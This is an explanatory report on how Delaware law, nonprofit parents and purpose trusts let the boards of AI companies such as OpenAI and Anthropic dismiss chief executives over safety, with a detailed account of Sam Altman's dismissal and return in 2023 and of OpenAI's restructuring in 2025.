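# How boards and trusts can remove the leaders of AI companies over safety

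## Who can dismiss a chief executive

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems limit or remove ordinary investors' power to choose directors. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the board of the operating company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the directors. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so both arrangements give someone other than investors and managers a way to act if the company's leader puts profit or speed ahead of safety. Safety-motivated removal means dismissing a leader over their handling of risks to the public, whether or not the law requires anyone to state that reason.

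The founders of both companies doubted that the profit motive alone would keep the risks of AI in check, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. Shielding a board from shareholders removes only part of that pressure, since employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits can also exert it. OpenAI's board faced such pressure in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Employees and investors can resist a dismissal, however, only if the board has the legal power to make one. Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs who may remove whom.

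### The chain of removal

A corporation's shareholders elect its directors, who form the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Officers, led by the chief executive, run the company from day to day. One person can hold all three roles, as founders often do.

The board normally chooses the chief executive. The Delaware Code leaves the method of choosing officers to the bylaws (a company's internal rules) or to the board, and it contains no rule on how to remove them. In 2014 John Gorman, who controlled a majority of the votes at the financial firm Westech Capital, tried to use that gap by amending the bylaws to let shareholders dismiss officers. He then declared the chief executive removed and took the job. Writing for the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, Noble (2015) ruled in *Gorman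 v. Salamone* that the new bylaw was invalid. He reasoned that deciding who runs the company is a substantive business decision, and that a board without that power could hardly set a long-term strategy. A majority shareholder who wants a different chief executive should use his votes to change the board.

Three years later another judge of the same court, J. Travis Laster, rejected a similar attempt at a company called TradingScreen. The company's existing bylaws already gave the board the power to elect and remove officers, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Invalidates Written Consent* (2018). Neither decision rules out every method of removal. The Delaware Code lets a company's charter, its founding document, give some of the board's powers to other people, so a charter could perhaps let an outside body dismiss the chief executive directly where a bylaw could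 not. Usually, though, such a body acts through the directors.

Removing directors is up to the shareholders. Holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause", so nobody has to prove misconduct. The Delaware Code has two exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If shareholders may cast all their votes for one candidate, a large enough minority can protect the director it elected. A company cannot use its bylaws to give directors more protection. Vice Chancellor Glasscock found that a bylaw requiring a two-thirds vote to remove directors conflicted with the statute.

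The special arrangements at AI companies are possible because a charter may give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only holders of that class vote on removing those directors without cause. The class has full voting power over those seats, though it can be tiny and nearly worthless as an investment.

Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only shareholders have that power, citing a 2010 Chancery decision. A chief executive who also sits on the board may therefore remain a director after being dismissed, unless the company ties the seat to the office, as Westech did.

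Under these rules, a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever can remove directors can influence that majority. In a typical startup, venture capital firms hold the power to remove directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these investors take board seats along with their preferred shares, and how control of the board then lets them influence the hiring and firing of senior management. OpenAI and Anthropic changed who holds the power to remove directors, and for what purpose.

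### Four holders of the power

A nonprofit parent is a charity or similar body that controls a company. If it elects the company's directors, it can also remove them and replace them with directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board originally oversaw the whole organization, so it could dismiss Altman directly in 2023. Since October 2025, the operating company, OpenAI Group, has had its own board, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. A nonprofit parent cannot remove directors whom other shareholders elect, and it may have only a veto over matters such as a merger. The parent has no shareholders, so no investor can buy enough votes to replace its board.

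A purpose trust holds property to advance a stated aim instead of for the benefit of named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes the original 2023 design. The trustees hold a special class of shares with a very small financial claim. Those shares at first elected one of five directors, a number due to rise to two and then three. Such a trust can remove the directors it elects, but it cannot remove directors elected by founders, employees or investors without cause, and it does not hire or fire officers. Anthropic's trustees also receive advance notice of certain major board actions, which gives them time to respond but no veto. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

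A golden share is usually a single share, in the hands of a government or a trust, that lets its holder veto named decisions such as a sale of the company. Its holder can remove nobody. If the list of decisions includes the appointment of a chief executive, the holder can turn down a successor, but somebody else still has to create the vacancy. A veto over dismissals does something quite different, because it protects the person in office. MPower Financing, a student lender, accepted such a term from two investment funds in 2025: it needs written consent from both before it may hire or fire management employees, as Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, records. Either fund alone can keep a manager in place against the board's wishes. (The same agreement gave the funds seven board seats between them, so they hold a power to appoint as well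 as one to block.)

Some founders hold a majority of the votes, often through a class of shares that carries extra votes. If the board has no staggered terms or reserved seats, such a founder can remove every director without giving a reason. The founder is very often also the chief executive. The board can still dismiss him, and after *Gorman* he probably could not reverse that by a direct shareholder vote. But he could replace the directors, and the new board could reappoint him. Directors who know this have to decide whether to risk their own seats for a dismissal that may last only a few days.

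### What directors may weigh, and who can sue

Even if directors have the votes to dismiss a chief executive, the company's legal form limits what they may consider. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors must aim at the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and may consider public safety only as a means to that end. A board could still defend dismissing a reckless chief executive as serving the company's long-term interest, because a product that injures people brings lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The business judgment rule also stops courts from second-guessing a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The board would have more trouble if it said it had dismissed the executive even though the recklessness was profitable.

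Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The directors can therefore say openly that they dismissed a leader to protect the public, even at a cost to shareholders.

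Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but no court there ruled directly on PBC directors' duties until the MPower case in July 2026. The company was about to breach its loan terms and needed cash. A committee of independent directors approved a deal that would raise the two funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this requirement cannot bind PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. He left open whether courts should still examine such a sale more strictly than an everyday business decision.

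He then dismissed the suit under a safe harbor in the statute. A director who makes a decision that involves the balancing duty satisfies his or her fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care, if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal, which concerned only one of the three interests, and they had not used their right to inspect the company's records for evidence about the other two. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a PBC board which acts on good information and without conflicts should have significant protection. (Simmerman also helped to draft Anthropic's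 trust.)

The case was about a financing, but the safe harbor is not limited to financings and appears to cover a decision to dismiss a chief executive over safety. It appears to cover a refusal to dismiss as well, so directors who study a safety complaint and keep the chief executive have the same protection as directors who study it and vote him out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites legal scholars who doubt, for this reason, that the PBC form can hold directors to their purpose. The form permits directors to act on that purpose, but someone else has to pressure them to do so.

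That pressure will seldom come from a lawsuit. Members of the public cannot enforce the balancing duty, even if the company's conduct affects them. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At a company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would therefore need $2 billion of shares if it were private but only $2 million if it were listed. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest does not act in bad faith or disloyally merely by failing to meet the duty, and charters customarily shield directors from paying damages for anything short of bad faith or disloyalty.

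A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purposes. If that purpose is safe AI, the directors of a charity that controls a company may, and arguably must, vote for safety even when it conflicts with the value of the charity's shares. Usually only the charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, and in Delaware donors cannot. The attorney general represents the public, which has no vote in the charity. The attorney general does not appoint or dismiss the company's chief executive but can sue when the charity's directors neglect its purpose, which gives the board a reason to listen before any suit begins. No attorney general has the same role under the PBC statute, where the right to enforce the balance comes from owning shares.

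Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, the terms of a purpose trust that is not a charity can name an "enforcer" and give that person the exclusive right to sue. If nobody holds the position, the Court of Chancery may appoint someone, but a person with only a general public interest in the trust's aim has no right to request this. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's original trust agreement gave enforcement rights to the company itself and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this choice curious. Shareholders might well sue trustees who damage the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let a profitable and unsafe strategy continue, so it is hard to see who would sue over inaction.

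### Counting votes on a board of seven

In a hypothetical company, a trust elects four of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three, including the chief executive. The trustees conclude that the chief executive is hiding safety problems and should be dismissed. The other two shareholder-elected directors support him. The company's charter and bylaws leave Delaware's standard voting rules unchanged.

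Under those rules, the board can act at a meeting only if a majority of the directors attend, which means four for a board of six or seven. A motion then needs the votes of a majority of those present. The directors could act without a meeting only by unanimous written consent, which the chief executive will not give.

| Situation | Present | For dismissal | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
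| All four trust directors agree | 7 | 4 | 3 | He goes |
| One trust director votes no | 7 | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| One trust director stays away | 6 | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One trust seat is vacant | 6 | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One trust seat is vacant and one opponent is absent | 5 | 3 | 2 | He goes |
| One trust seat is vacant and all three opponents stay away | 3 | 0 | 0 | No valid meeting |

A majority of one seat is therefore fragile. With four directors, the trust's side can hold a valid meeting alone and win any vote, but if it drops to three it can do neither, and the chief executive's allies can stop the board from acting by not attending. Something similar happened at Westech in February 2015. The chief executive and two allies voted to end a board meeting before a vote on his removal, and the two remaining directors reconvened on another telephone line and voted him out. Noble held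 the vote invalid because two directors were not a majority of a board with at least four members.

If one of their directors dissents, the trustees in the example can remove her without cause and elect someone else, provided the board has no staggered terms or the charter allows it. They cannot safely tell the replacement how to vote, because she owes her duties to the company and has to inform herself before deciding. She may end up agreeing with her predecessor. This process also gives the chief executive time to work out what is happening and start calling investors and staff. A vacancy is easier to fill, but only if the trustees had a candidate ready before the crisis began.

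If the charter required five votes to dismiss a chief executive, the trust's four directors could not do it alone. If it gave each of them two votes, which Delaware law also permits, they could still win by six votes to five if one of them voted against dismissal.

The trustees cannot learn from this arithmetic whether the chief executive is hiding something, or whether the company would hold together the week after he left. Two questions therefore apply to every company with such a power. The first is whether the power is usable, meaning that its holders have the knowledge, votes and support to dismiss a leader and make the dismissal last. The second is whether it is credible, meaning that the chief executive, who has the most to lose, expects them to use it if given reason.

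## OpenAI in November 2023: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board. No court had overruled them, and nobody outside the board could vote them out. The case shows in unusual detail how the power to remove a chief executive works under pressure, partly because several participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

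### A nonprofit in charge of a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected donors to give. That March OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes with a limit on their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would own whatever the company earned beyond the caps.

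*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the nonprofit's board kept control of the business. The nonprofit owned a small company that ran OpenAI LP as its general partner, while the investors stayed passive. The same company managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School, but got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

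OpenAI says in its Charter, a statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. However, as at most charities, members of the public could not sue the directors for neglecting the mission.

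OpenAI had already warned investors in the subsidiary's operating agreement that the subsidiary might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investor agreement from April of that year, opens with a notice that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make money.

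OpenAI also had rules for directors' conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company at one time, and only those without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI could not apply such rules to its staff, because it hoped to attract them with "startup-like equity". The profit caps did little to reduce employees' interest in the company's value, since their stakes could still multiply many times over. Weiss (2026) argues that profit caps are often ineffective, especially when the holders of equity have strategic aims or can benefit through indirect channels. Microsoft was such a holder, since it wanted OpenAI's technology as well as a return.

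### How four directors could remove two

Only shareholders can remove directors in an ordinary Delaware corporation, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. Its bylaws, adopted in January 2016 and later sent to California's charity regulator with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the directors the nonprofit's only members and gave members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, with or without cause.

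An OpenAI board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, but a majority of the members could act at any time by signing a written consent, without meeting or warning the rest. Four directors could therefore remove the other two from the board by written consent. As the entire remaining board, the four could then dismiss the chief executive by unanimous consent, since officers served at the board's pleasure. *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the crisis, describes the same majority power over board seats and calls the board "answerable only to itself".

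The plan to remove Altman needed four of the board's six votes, so any one of the four directors behind it could have stopped it. In 2019 the board had consisted of three employees and five outsiders. By November 2023 several outsiders had left, and the board had three employees and three outsiders.

| Director | Other role | November 17 | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and board seat | Chief executive, off the board until March 2024 |
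| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost his board seat, then quit | President, off the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | For dismissal | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | For dismissal | On the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | For dismissal | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | For dismissal | Off the board |

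### The memo

Sutskever gave the best account of the preparations on October 1, 2025, when lawyers questioned him under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, had sued the company, Altman and others in 2024. Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

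The independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent the memo in a self-deleting form because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". When asked what action he had thought appropriate in Altman's case, Sutskever answered "Termination". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

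Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her questioning on how little Sutskever had done to check them. For example, he wrote in the memo that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had not spoken to other people named in the memo either. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He told Eddy that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters in such cases.

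Relations on the board were already poor. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues had published a paper that, according to Aprill et al., said the release of ChatGPT had led competitors to rush and try to get around their own safety reviews. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a direct rival, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He talked to Altman about asking Toner to leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but a few weeks later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

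### From Friday to Tuesday

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday, November 17. It said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023), but it gave no example. It named Murati interim chief executive, predicted a "seamless transition", and said that Brockman would step down as chair but remain president.

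Brockman was not at the meeting. Fan and Nguyen record his account that Murati was the only member of management who knew in advance. Brockman resigned the same day. By evening there were reports of three more departures, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

On Saturday, as investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, reporters learned that the board was considering it. Sutskever testified that the directors were also discussing a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He did not know which company had approached the other. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic's leaders were excited but saw practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Drew also reported this testimony in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks,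 Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The proposal had some basis in OpenAI's principles, since the company had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

At a meeting with the directors after the dismissal, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The Charter gave her some support, because the mission was safe AGI and the company was a means to it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought she was definitely wrong in November 2023.

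On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, and she returned to her old post. During her two days in charge, she had championed the effort to bring back Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed an open letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also wanted two new lead independent directors, and proposed Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever, who had voted for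 the dismissal three days before, also signed.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement in principle. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Altman would return and that Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat, which gave the new board three members. In messages to staff on November 29, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that the board would oversee an independent review. Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees or customers.

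The directors who left won concessions in return for resigning. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on it, and outsiders would review what had happened. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, on the day it announced the results of the review.

### Was it about safety?

The new board chose the law firm WilmerHale for the review. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. They found that it was not caused by worries about safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it told investors and customers.

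That is strong evidence against calling this a safety-motivated removal, but it has limits. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, gained their seats through the settlement that restored Altman, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis. OODA Loop (2024) notes that OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed what they heard. However, Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. Some of the findings also favor the old board. The lawyers concluded that its public statement accurately described its reasons, and Taylor told reporters that it had acted in good faith.

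Toner's account agrees with much of the summary. On November 29, 2023, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow down OpenAI's work. According to Fortune (2026), at the trial in May 2026 she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. After the review, she and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024). They did not accuse Altman of releasing something dangerous.

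Sutskever came closer to doing so. He testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. His memo also contained at least one charge directly related to safety. Based on Murati's screenshots, he accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, another senior executive, thought about the company's Deployment Safety Board and a new model called GPT-4 Turbo. If Altman had misled a colleague to get a model past a safety check, that would be serious even if the model turned out to be harmless. But Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the check or whether Altman had been for or against it.

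Murati's complaints reached the directors largely through that memo. One section concerned "subtle retaliation" by Altman after she gave him critical feedback, and included her written review of him. Her grievances, as Sutskever passed them on, were mostly about how Altman managed people. She was also working for his return within two days of his dismissal, so she cannot have thought that the company would be safer without him whatever the consequences of removing him.

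The lawyers and the former directors therefore disagree less than their supporters do. Both say that the board had stopped trusting Altman. At an ordinary company that would be a complaint about management, but OpenAI's board was the main safeguard against a chief executive who took too many risks, and it depended on him for much of what it knew. If the directors could not believe what he told them about a new model, they could not judge whether to release it. Aprill and her co-authors argue on similar grounds that the directors were doing their duty to the charity if they were trying to find out whether Altman was serving its purposes. Concern for safety probably explains why candor mattered so much to the four directors. But there is little sign that they acted because of any particular danger, so the dismissal is at best a partial example of a removal over safety.

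Altman also has a good case. The lawyers found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him answer its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The employees who signed the letter, many of whom knew OpenAI's research at first hand, rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast without regard for safety. Some of the behavior described as lying could also have a kinder explanation. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That may have been deceit, or Altman may have been putting off a quarrel between two valued scientists. Toner's paper praised a competitor, which many chief executives would object to a director doing in print, and Sutskever objected too. But Altman admitted in March 2024 that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and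 care".

Nearly every witness had something at stake. When Sutskever testified, he still owned part of OpenAI, had founded a competitor, and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Musk, whose lawyers collected much of the evidence, owned a rival AI company. Altman told the court that Musk had been determined to control OpenAI.

### Why a lawful decision did not hold

The WilmerHale lawyers found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority. Nobody else had a vote, so the employees could only demand that the directors resign.

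The board's trouble began when it announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid", a serious accusation that left employees unable to tell what he had done. They might have learned this from the memo, but it was confidential and relied heavily on material from Murati, who was now running the company. Releasing it would have exposed her as a source. The board may also have worried about a defamation suit or about its evidence. For days it told employees almost nothing, while they heard from colleagues who wanted Altman back.

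Few people had any warning. The lawyers noted that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable without telling "key stakeholders". The four directors thought the dismissal would ease problems within management and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever, who worked alongside the staff every day, had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Secrecy had an advantage, since a warning to Microsoft or to senior staff would probably have reached Altman within hours, and the dismissal needed all four votes. But it also meant that on Friday evening no investor, and no executive except possibly Murati, was ready to defend the board's decision.

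Both of the interim chief executives whom the board chose to replace Altman helped to bring him back. The directors appointed Mira Murati without making sure that she would support the dismissal, and within two days she was working to reverse it. Emmett Shear, who replaced her, came from outside the company when its staff were already in revolt. Altman later thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in reaching the settlement.

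The dismissal jeopardized employees' chance to sell some of their shares. In September 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. At the lower figure, an employee who owned 0.01% of the company had a stake worth $8 million. Aprill and colleagues remark that the protest letter would have meant more from people with no such financial interest. The signatures could still have been sincere, since many employees presumably admired Altman and feared for their projects as well as wanting the money. Nobody can tell from a list of names how much each motive mattered.

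Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. An employee who resigns alone gives up colleagues, research and access to computing power. Microsoft had plenty of computers and was already paying for much of the work, so employees who moved there together would lose far less, and each new signature made staying behind less attractive. An expert quoted in Fortune (2023) observed that OpenAI's investors had little formal say but much influence, because they provided the capital. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for suppliers and employees with a large stake in a company's future profits. OpenAI's founders had taken great care to keep investors from controlling the board, but they left the company dependent on Microsoft and on a workforce that it could not replace.

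The offer also weakened the best argument for refusing to take Altman back. Toner's reply to the executives made sense if the end of OpenAI meant that its work would stop or pass to more careful people. But with Microsoft's offer, the same researchers would probably have continued the same work under Altman, at a company with no nonprofit above it. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have concluded on Monday night that taking him back was the lesser evil. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

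Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman, not the board, seemed to be in charge after his return, because of the power he had built up inside OpenAI and in the wider technology industry. The advocacy group Public Citizen urged California's attorney general to investigate whether the business now effectively controlled the nonprofit that was supposed to govern it.

### Did the board simply have a weak case?

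Another explanation is that the board lost mainly because its grounds were too weak, and that structure and money mattered much less. The board had one long memo, much of it secondhand, from a colleague who had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. It had not interviewed the people involved or heard Altman's answer, and it could not point in public to an accident, a suppressed test result or a broken promise. The board asked employees who knew Altman well to accept his removal on trust, and they reasonably refused. If this explanation is right, a board with solid proof might have kept its staff, and the episode is weak evidence about whether a board could dismiss a leader who had in fact endangered the public.

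Much of this is persuasive, especially the criticism of how the directors gathered their evidence. But the employees cannot have rejected the case on its merits, because most of them never saw it. When they signed on Monday, only a few sentences were public. Sutskever and Murati, the two insiders who knew the memo's contents best, did turn against the dismissal, but neither seems to have done so because the charges had proved false. Sutskever confirmed in 2025 that the accusation of lying had been his view. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his mind about the safety-board episode, he said no. He regretted the consequences and the lack of firsthand evidence, which is different from deciding that Altman had been candid.

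The lawyers' finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not settle whether the board was justified in dismissing him. The board could dismiss him without cause, so it needed only to decide in good faith that someone else should lead the company. Directors routinely replace chief executives whose conduct falls well short of requiring it.

The two explanations are also connected. The directors could have built a stronger case by questioning a dozen people over several weeks, but Altman would almost certainly have heard about it, and he needed to win over only one of the four to save his job. They acted quickly and got the votes, but then had little evidence to show the people whose support they needed next. A better-prepared board might have hired its own lawyers early, had two or three senior employees confirm the main charges in their own names, and published a fuller statement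 on the Friday. Even then, Microsoft could have made the same offer, and the staff would have had the same shares to sell. Stronger evidence would have won over some of the 670, but very probably not most of them by Monday. Clear proof that Altman had hidden a serious danger might, however, have made Microsoft slower to hire him.

The trial ended without properly testing the charges. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Ruwitch (2026), he asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up to $150 billion to the nonprofit and to remove both men from their posts, which would have done by court order what the board had failed to do. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides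 with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that neither she nor the jury ruled on the merits, although hours of testimony had dealt with Altman's integrity. Musk's lead counsel indicated that Musk would appeal.

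Six months later, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the dynamics behind the dismissal as contested. One document from the trial is relevant to any future attempt to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, dismissal has required two-thirds of the operating company's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Shopifreaks, 2026).

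## OpenAI since October 2025: a nonprofit that appoints the company's board

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would have run the company, and the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). (Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the plan by lawyers, an AI policy group and a former OpenAI employee.) The nonprofit would have owned a minority of the shares and had no power to choose the directors, who choose the chief executive.

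OpenAI dropped that part of the plan within five months, partly for reasons other than safety. In February 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company might give the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk. That May, OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit's directors had decided to keep control after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with one of Not For Private Gain's lawyers, the two attorneys general blocked an attempt to sideline the nonprofit's board completely.

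At the end of October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control. In return, OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, by Not For Private Gain's count, most of which appear in both the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel statement from Delaware. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission. The Foundation no longer manages the business itself, but it appoints the directors who do and has kept a direct say over safety.

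### Class N shares

The Foundation owns two kinds of shares in OpenAI Group. Its ordinary shares, 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, give it a claim on profits. As long as it holds its Class N shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the company's board.

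OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, or to sell itself or its main assets. It also needs that approval to change its charter or bylaws in a way that would hurt the holder of Class N shares in particular, to issue more Class N shares, or to create other shares that vote on directors, except Class B common stock. The company's managers therefore cannot dilute the Foundation's power to appoint directors without its agreement.

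These vetoes would not stop the Foundation's own directors from giving that power away, so California's attorney general receives at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. Delaware's attorney general also receives notice of these changes, which Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as "significant changes in corporate governance". In California, members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. Neither state requires notice before a director or the chief executive is replaced, so the Foundation would not have to wait 21 days to do either.

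Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. On this view, that failure could breach a duty to the public. In July 2026 Bracy wrote that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

### The other shareholders' vote

In the usual Delaware arrangement, only the class of shares that elects a director can remove that director without cause. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter also allows a two-thirds vote of its shareholders to remove directors, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board (three of the present nine directors) in any twelve months.

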